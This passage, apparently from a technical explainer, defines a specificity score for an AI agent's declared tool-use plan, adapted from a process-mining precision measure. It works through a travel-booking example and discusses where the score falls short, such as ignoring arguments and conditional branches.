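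Neither weights nor timestamps would expose a vague plan, so its specificity needs a separate score. One precision measure that Syring and colleagues describe counts how many activities the model allows at each point in a logged run, then compares the average with the total number of activities. An evaluator could adapt it for a declared plan. With T for the number of available tools and a for the average number the plan allowed at each call:

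specificity = (T − a) / (T − 1)

Specificity ranges from 0, for a plan that allows any tool at any time, to 1, for a plan with a fixed sequence that allows one tool at a time. If the travel plan let the agent search and check the policy in either order, the run S C B R would have two permitted tools at the first call and one at each of the others. The average is 1.25, so this useful flexibility lowers specificity by only 0.05, to 0.95. The plan to "look things up, then arrange the trip" allows 2, 6, 6, 4 and 4 tools at the five calls in S C X B R, which gives a specificity of only 0.32.

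This score doesn't cover arguments, so "book a flight" and "book a flight for 12 May" count as equally specific. The evaluator would have to check separately that the plan states the date and a price limit. A high score also isn't always desirable. When the agent can't yet know which step will be needed, its plan should state the condition, such as "if the trip needs approval, hold a seat and ask the manager". The user can approve that plan in advance, and the evaluator can compare the run with the branch that applied after the policy check.
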